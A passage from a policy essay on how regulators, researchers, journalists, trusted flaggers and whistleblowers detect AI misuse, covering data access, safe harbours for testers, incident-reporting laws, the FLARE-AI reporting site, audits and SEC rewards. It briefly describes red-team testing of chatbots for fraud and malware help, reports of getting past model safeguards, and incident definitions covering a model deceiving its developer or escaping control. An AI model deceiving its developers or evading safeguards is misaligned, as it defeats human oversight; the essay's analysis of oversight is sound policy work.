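Government secrecy could remove much of this protection. The directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so an engineer with a security clearance might commit a crime by revealing what she knows. The AI Office's tool would not help her much, because the AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

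### Researchers' access to data

Researchers outside a company need access to its data, and Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some of them a right to it. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include X, Facebook and YouTube.

Researchers can collect data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them, if they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Both universities and nonprofit groups qualify. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to request non-public data. To do so, they must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European headquarters. The research must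 concern risks to society in the EU or how well the platform reduces them. If the regulator approves the request, the platform must supply the data, though it can propose an alternative if supplying the data would expose trade secrets or create a security problem.

Article 40 could have improved the estimates of Grok's sexualised images. Nonprofits such as AI Forensics could use the public route to collect pictures from X, and an approved university team could ask for X's records of who requested each edit. But newspaper reporters do not normally qualify as researchers, and Article 40 does not cover Grok's standalone app unless the Commission designates it.

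Most AI services and cloud storage fall outside Article 40 for a similar reason. A private archive on Azure isn't a public platform, however large. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold, so the Commission could designate it as a search engine. Even if it did, researchers probably couldn't obtain private conversations, where much of the misuse occurs.

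A right to data doesn't guarantee that a company will provide it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X had earlier sued CCDH over how the group collected data from the platform. An American judge dismissed the suit in 2024, but a small organisation can struggle to pay for even a successful defence.

### A safe harbour for testing AI systems

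People who test an AI system for dangerous behaviour often have to break its provider's rules. To find out whether a chatbot will help with fraud, for instance, a researcher has to ask it to. The provider may ban the account, and in the United States the researcher may also worry about laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks.

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to penalise researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. A legal safe harbour protects them from lawsuits or prosecution, while a technical one protects their accounts from bans or at least gives them a quick way to appeal. Researchers typically have to avoid harming real users, protect any private data they come across, and give the company time to fix a problem before they publish it.

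In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on AI companies to protect independent researchers. The 34-author paper behind their proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argues that AI companies should copy conventions from software security. Many software companies already invite outsiders to report weaknesses and promise not to sue those who follow their rules. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. That policy protects people who look for security weaknesses, but it is less clear whether it covers someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist answers or encourages self-harm.

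Companies reasonably object to broad safe-harbour promises, because a criminal who gets caught could claim to be a researcher. Requiring people to register before they start would make that excuse harder to use, but it would also tell the company who was testing its product and when. Safe harbours that depend on a company's goodwill are weak when the research would embarrass it most.

Tests for child abuse images are a harder problem because creating or possessing the evidence can itself be a crime, whatever a company has promised the tester. In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal exception that would let authorised organisations check whether image models can produce such material.

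A safe harbour helps researchers find out what customers could do with a model, but not what they are actually doing with it. It would have protected Shen and colleagues when they asked suspicious chatbots in the GPT Store for malware, but it would not have helped anyone discover Unit 8200's archive or the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations.

### Why companies rarely have to report misuse

Frontier developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York's deadline will be 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the 72 hours from when a company knows enough to reasonably believe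 that an incident has occurred, so the company can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.

The two states define these incidents almost identically. Both definitions include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by the theft of a model's files or by loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Most of these dangers come from the model itself. The table shows whether the misuse cases already described would have met California's definition if the law had applied to them.

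| Case | Why it would probably not be a critical safety incident |
|---|---|
| Chinese espionage with Claude | People approved the main steps, and nobody has reported deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Hacking of Mexican government bodies | People directed the attacks, and nobody has reported harm on that scale |
| Russian and Iranian influence operations | Propaganda is not on the list |
| Sexualised images by Grok | Image abuse is not on the list |
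| Tumbler Ridge | The attacker killed eight people, far below the threshold, and ChatGPT did not act on its own |
| Israeli phone-call archive on Azure | Surveillance is not on the list |

The 24-hour rule would not have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker either. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and a user's threat to kill several people does not count as one.

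The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include a single death, serious damage to property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the duty to report applies only to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and of the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU is still phasing in its rules for high-risk systems. A voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models also lists serious cyberattacks, so a company that has signed it might have to report a hacking campaign like the one in Mexico.

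*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that EU incident reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, but the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. As of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had made AI-specific incident reporting compulsory.

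Keeping these duties narrow has practical advantages. Providers ban so many accounts that a regulator receiving a report about each one would struggle to find the important cases. A report about a customer also reveals private conversations, which a report about a faulty model need not do. But a law could require companies to report serious misuse, such as a confirmed break-in at a government agency, without covering every banned account.

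American law already requires companies to report one type of misuse. Online companies that learn of apparent child abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even if no model malfunctioned and the case involves few people, but they do not have to search for it.

### A public site for reporting AI flaws

On 1 July 2026, a group of researchers launched FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report a problem with an AI system. Knight's WIRED article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026) gives the examples of a chatbot writing malware or leaking personal information.

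The site is meant to fix a confusing system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing channels for reporting AI problems, run by companies, security agencies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so a conscientious researcher might have to fill in a dozen forms.

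People reporting a problem through FLARE-AI first state whether it has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could exploit it, and whether it involves child abuse material. The site does not accept such material and directs people who have it to the proper authorities. Everyone else answers between six and 30 questions. The site then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and the user chooses who should receive it.

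At launch, the site was still a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The published evidence of use comes from before the launch, when security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. They identified confusing terms and missing answer options, which the developers fixed. These sessions show that people could complete the form, but not that anyone repaired a model as a result. Longpre and colleagues leave the site's effect on reporting rates and response times to future research.

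FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. This protects the people who file them and avoids creating a list of unrepaired weaknesses for attackers to steal. It also means the public can't see how many reports people have made, or whether 500 of them concern the same chatbot. Knight's comparison of FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a site that shows how many people are reporting a fault with an online service, is misleading in this respect.

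The FLARE-AI site suits someone who has found a way past a model's safeguards better than someone who suspects another person of misusing a model. A bank clerk who sees a series of oddly phrased scam letters could submit a report, but probably couldn't say which model had written them. Using the site does not give whistleblowers legal protection or fulfill a company's legal duty to report incidents.

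Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that reporting schemes can receive a flood of minor complaints and need a credible organisation behind them. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would give that role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The agency would have to set standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them.

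## Whether regulators should rely on outside detection

People who report AI misuse to a provider, a newspaper or a site such as FLARE-AI usually have no right to an answer. Microsoft chose to investigate the Guardian's claims about Azure, and OpenAI chose to remove most of the chatbots on the list Shen and colleagues sent it. Regulators could leave these choices to the companies, build oversight that doesn't depend on outsiders, or require companies to act on what outsiders find.

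### Oversight by auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts to check AI companies' safety claims and practices, with access to internal records, staff and the models themselves. Misuse by customers, such as cyberattacks, is one of four types of risk the audits would cover. Brundage and colleagues consider assessments based on public information "valuable but insufficient", because many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret.

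A newspaper investigates when it has a source and expects readers to care. A regulator can't order it to test a company's fraud classifiers and retest them the next year, but auditors can do both. California and New York already require developers to report certain incidents themselves.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for advanced AI in general. They say the leading companies should soon move up a level, which would give auditors more access and make them rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the top level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, a company that wanted to hide misuse from its auditors might succeed.

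Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them, as critics said Arthur Andersen did with Enron. Brundage and colleagues want rules that make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a lenient firm, and impose a waiting period on people who move between audit jobs and the industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors.

Microsoft's two reviews of its work for the Israeli military show how much hired investigators' findings depend on what they look for. Microsoft paid outside firms to work on both, but only the second, which had the Guardian's precise allegations to check, found evidence of a problem. A supporter of auditing could reply that the first review was a one-off, and that a regular auditor with the right to choose what to examine would have asked about a huge store of data held for an intelligence agency. That is plausible, but nobody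 has tried this kind of auditing.

Auditing looks much better in the Tumbler Ridge case. An auditor could have examined a sample of the users OpenAI had banned for violent messages but not reported to the police, and questioned the threshold for reporting before anyone died. A journalist could not have done this without a leak.

The EU already requires the largest online platforms to pay for yearly audits, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines. Despite this requirement, X left Grok out of three annual risk reports. Auditors also have little to examine when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

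### Support without dependence

Other researchers want governments to strengthen outside detection without making oversight depend on it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend more investment in open-source monitoring because nobody tracks scheming across all companies' models. Outsiders can do this work without classified information, investigative powers or a partnership with an AI company. It could also produce a warning within minutes, whereas news-based databases can take days or months to add an incident. Longpre and colleagues' proposed safe harbour for people who test AI systems would likewise supplement other forms of oversight.

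The argument against relying more heavily on outside detection is that it is patchy and, as Jiao and colleagues warned, may depend on a few specialised reporters. A regulator that counted on them might not hire its own investigators, and would then have nobody to examine misuse that newspapers never report.

Companies can ignore even well-funded investigators. Microsoft cleared the Israeli ministry three months after the AP's report, and xAI answered Reuters with an insult.

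Publicity or a private warning is sometimes enough to make a company act, as it was with the chatbots in OpenAI's store. But OpenAI had little to lose by removing them, while Microsoft's work with Unit 8200 was lucrative. Companies are probably least likely to act voluntarily against their most valuable customers.

### A duty to answer outside reports

Several organisations want the law to make companies respond to reports. e-Enfance, a French child protection charity, wants online platforms to acknowledge its reports immediately, say how long a decision will take, and explain the decision even if they take no action. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) wants the EU to set clear rules on how platforms receive and process reports.

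Human Rights Watch and five partner organisations made a similar demand the day after Microsoft suspended services to the Israeli unit, asking the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. They cited the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which call for extra checks in conflict zones. Microsoft publicly endorses those principles, but they are not legally binding.

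For AI providers, a binding version could combine four measures:

- a deadline for investigating credible outside reports
- a priority channel for organisations that a regulator has vetted
- rewards for informants
- public funding for incident monitoring

A deadline would have had a limited effect on the Azure case. If Microsoft had been required to respond to the AP's article within 30 days, it might simply have cleared the ministry two months earlier. For a better answer, the law would also have to require the company to say which records it had examined, and let a regulator check them.

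### How trusted flaggers have fared

The EU already has a priority channel for reporting illegal content on online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), national regulators can make an expert organisation a *trusted flagger*. Platforms must handle its notices first and without undue delay, but they still decide whether to remove the content. In *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, Jahangir (2026) counts 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries by November 2026, including child protection hotlines, fact-checkers and anti-piracy firms.

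YouTube had a trusted flagger scheme long before the law required one, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes an EU study that found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. AI providers could therefore set up priority channels without waiting for a law.

e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) gives separate results for each platform. Better Internet for Kids summarises the results of Point de Contact, another French organisation. For the German consumer federation, Table.Media's *Trusted Flagger* (2026) gives the number of reports, and vzbv itself says that platforms deleted about half of the content.

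| Who flagged, and where | Notices in 2025 | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-Enfance, TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| e-Enfance, Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| e-Enfance, Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| e-Enfance, YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| e-Enfance, X | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Point de Contact, all services | 29,640 | 28,800 | 97% |
| vzbv, all services | 60 | About 30 | About 50% |

The type of content explains some of the variation. Platforms removed 99.88% of the child protection material that Point de Contact reported, but INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) gives a removal rate of 64% for intimate images shared without consent, the closest match to Grok's pictures. Moderators can see that a photograph of child abuse is illegal, but they can't tell from an intimate picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

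X replied to every notice from e-Enfance but removed less than a quarter of the reported content. A company could therefore meet a deadline for answering reports and still do very little. The low removal rate might also mean that some notices were mistaken, since the figures come from the flaggers and X may disagree with them. The figures also don't show how much the flaggers' special status helped, because they aren't compared with figures for similar reports from ordinary users.

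Small organisations struggle to find the time, money and staff for this work. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Others had no extra money or staff for the role. One platform accepted only ten links at a time, through a page that expired after an hour. The seven had volunteered, and the researchers did not speak to the platforms. But vzbv has also complained of a form limited to ten entries.

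A similar channel for AI misuse would require providers to accept the text itself and search their records for it, as OpenAI did when a scammer texted one of its investigators. A trusted flagger can send a platform the link to a particular post, but someone who receives a scam letter written by a chatbot has no link to the account that produced it and may not know which company's model wrote it. The channel would still miss most private misuse. More than half of e-Enfance's 4,150 removal requests concerned private messages, which the trusted flagger rules do not cover.

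### What the SEC pays for tips

The SEC, the American financial regulator, rewards people who voluntarily give it original information if that information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The rewards come from a fund financed by penalties, so taxpayers do not pay for them directly.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records 48 whistleblower awards. Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) gives the total for the year before, and Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) covers the latest figures. Law firms published the last two, and such firms can earn money from whistleblowers' claims.

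| Year to 30 September | Awards | Total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A potential informant can't count on any of this money. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Rewards also depend on how many cases the regulator brings. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 that year, with about $1.1 billion in penalties and repayments. Awards often come years after a tip, so this drop could reduce the number of awards in later years.

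Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The agency can permanently bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and barred five that year. An AI regulator would need a similar power.

These figures don't show whether rewards bring out frauds that would otherwise stay hidden, but Dyck, Morse and Zingales offer some evidence that they do. In American health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in the study's sample, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care may also differ in other ways.

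Few of the AI cases would have led to a reward, because rewards are given only when there is a fine. No regulator is known to have fined Microsoft over the archive or OpenAI over its decision not to call the police. Fines under California's SB 53 are at most $1 million per violation, so the fine for a single violation would not meet the SEC's minimum for a reward. Even if it did, a 30% reward would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI.

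Rewards could also draw sources away from the press. The SEC gives awards only to people who send it the information, and it cut eight awards in 2025 because the informants had waited too long. An AI company employee hoping for a reward would have good reason to go to the regulator first and stay quiet in public. That might end the misuse sooner but delay the public's learning about it.

### Reporters as part of enforcement

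If a newspaper article could trigger an official investigation, some sources might stop talking to reporters. The Israeli intelligence officers who described the Azure archive to journalists might not have done so if they had seen them as working for a foreign regulator. A company facing a fine would also want to discredit the article, and might ask a court for the reporter's notes. One trusted flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that platforms in court "need to discredit our evidence", and that the organisation was making itself vulnerable while working for free.

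A duty that applied only to the company could avoid much of this danger. Reporters would publish as usual, with no obligation to the regulator, which would rely on the company's own records. Microsoft's second review shows that this can work, because its investigators did not need to know who the Guardian's sources were.

People who report directly to a company need protection too. EDPB (2026), a consultation report by the EU's data protection board, notes support for the board's guidance that platforms should not have to identify people who report illegal content unless strictly necessary.

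Governments would still have to decide which reports were credible. If only approved newspapers or organisations could trigger an investigation, a government could exclude the ones that criticised it. The law could instead set a standard of evidence that a rumour would not meet, such as named documents or details that the provider can check, and apply it equally to bloggers and famous newspapers.

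A priority channel can also give the state more power. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor social media and seek trusted flagger status. According to Jahangir, 28 rights groups objected that platforms would treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders". The Commission says its proposal respects the difference between a notice and an order. But its draft guidelines advise against giving the status to authorities that can issue removal orders, and the proposal would let Frontex ask national authorities to issue them.

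### Would providers stop looking?

A company that expects others to find misuse may spend less on finding it. One of the flaggers interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues thought the scheme already let social media companies pass on responsibility for illegal content while keeping the profits. EU law can add to this temptation, because platforms are generally not liable for illegal posts they don't know about and so might prefer not to know. The DSA tries to prevent this by stating that companies don't lose their protection just because they search in good faith.

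Fines could preserve a provider's incentive to look for misuse. Suppose a provider spends $10 million a year on a team that finds 100 serious cases, and outsiders would eventually find 60 of them anyway. If the law punishes providers only for ignoring reports, this one can save $10 million by closing the team and waiting. If the law also imposes a $200,000 fine for each case that outsiders find and the provider could reasonably have caught, waiting would cost $12 million in fines (60 × $200,000), which is more than the team costs.

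These fines would give the provider no reason to look for the other 40 cases, which outsiders can't see. Auditors would have to check whether it looks for them. The fines could also make providers too quick to ban people. York (2026) explains in *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission* that the two free-expression groups have long wanted EU law to preserve limits on companies' liability for what users do. Without such limits, banning a suspected customer is safer for a company than investigating the suspicion. A law could reduce that pressure by punishing a failure to investigate rather than a reasonable decision to keep the customer.

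### The privacy cost of looking harder

Stricter monitoring requirements for providers would mean more automated scanning of everyone's conversations, and probably more reading by staff. EU law bars governments from making online platforms monitor everything their users post, but it lets companies search voluntarily. The EDPB guidance accepts that a company's "legitimate interest" can justify voluntary searches under privacy law. A chatbot conversation is usually more private than a post, so a compulsory search of conversations would be harder to defend.

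Investigating specific reports intrudes on far fewer people than scanning for misuse, which processes every customer's conversations. A provider that follows up 500 credible reports a year might examine the records of a few thousand customers. If it can start with billing and usage records, as Microsoft's investigators did, it may not need to read any content.

A provider can't investigate conversations that its staff can't read or that it never kept, as happens under zero data retention. A duty to investigate could push companies back towards storing everyone's conversations for weeks. Lawmakers could instead require a provider to start keeping a particular customer's records once it receives a credible report about them. This would protect everyone else's privacy, but the provider would have no record of what that customer did before the report.

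### Money, lawsuits and visas

Outside investigators can lose their funding or freedom to work much faster than regulators can replace them. By mid-2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online influence campaigns and child exploitation, had lost most of its staff and stopped its work on elections. Republicans in Congress had demanded its documents, and conservative activists had sued over research they considered part of a government effort to censor Americans. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the group under outside pressure, and said the founding grants were running out.

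In January 2025 the US government froze most of its foreign aid, including $268 million for independent media, according to Reporters Without Borders. In March it put almost all of Voice of America's staff on leave and tried to end funding for the broadcaster RFE/RL. Both broadcasters have reported on influence operations that OpenAI also investigated. RFE/RL challenged the decision in court and kept working.

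X's failed lawsuit against CCDH was one of several. X also sued Media Matters, an American media watchdog, over a report that showed large companies' adverts next to pro-Nazi posts. X argued that the group had manipulated its accounts to produce pairings that hardly any real users saw. The New York Times reported that by July 2025, Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal costs from this and related disputes. A lawsuit like this can ruin a small organisation even if the organisation wins.

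In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. It accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions they disliked. Ahmed was a legal resident of the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. In January 2026, CCDH published its estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had generated.

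Heise online counted only four trusted flaggers in Germany. HateAid is one of them, but this official status did not protect its leaders from another country's government. The first German flagger, REspect!, faced hatred and defamation after its appointment. Critics have called trusted flaggers an opinion police.

This record suggests that regulators should not depend on any one outside group and that these groups need more secure funding. Investigators who rely on direct government grants can lose them after an election, while money from AI companies threatens their independence. Trusted flaggers have to show that they are independent of platforms, and one told Sekwenz and colleagues that this meant accepting little or no money from platforms. A levy on AI companies, paid into a fund that neither the companies nor ministers controlled, would reduce both risks. The SEC's fund is a partial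 model because wrongdoers pay into it and the law sets the range of the awards.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could test. They could send similar reports through the priority and ordinary forms and compare the results to see whether priority channels work. When a newspaper exposes misuse at an audited company, a regulator could compare auditors with leaks by checking whether past auditors had access to the relevant records and what they made of them. Researchers could also test whether providers search less when outsiders search more, but they would need figures on staff and spending that companies rarely publish.

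It would be harder to measure whether sources would stop talking to the press, because nobody can count the people who decided not to call a reporter. Interviews with past sources might give some idea.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose that scanning all private conversations would prevent one more killing a year and send the police to 500 harmless people. Some people would accept that trade-off and others would reject it. People also disagree about whether, when the evidence is unclear, the customer should bear the risk of wrongly losing a service or the victim should bear the risk of continued misuse.

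The dispute over the visa bans mixes the two kinds of disagreement. X has the records to settle the factual question of whether CCDH counted Grok's images correctly. But a better count would not resolve whether a private group should urge governments and advertisers to pressure a platform, which is a question about free speech.
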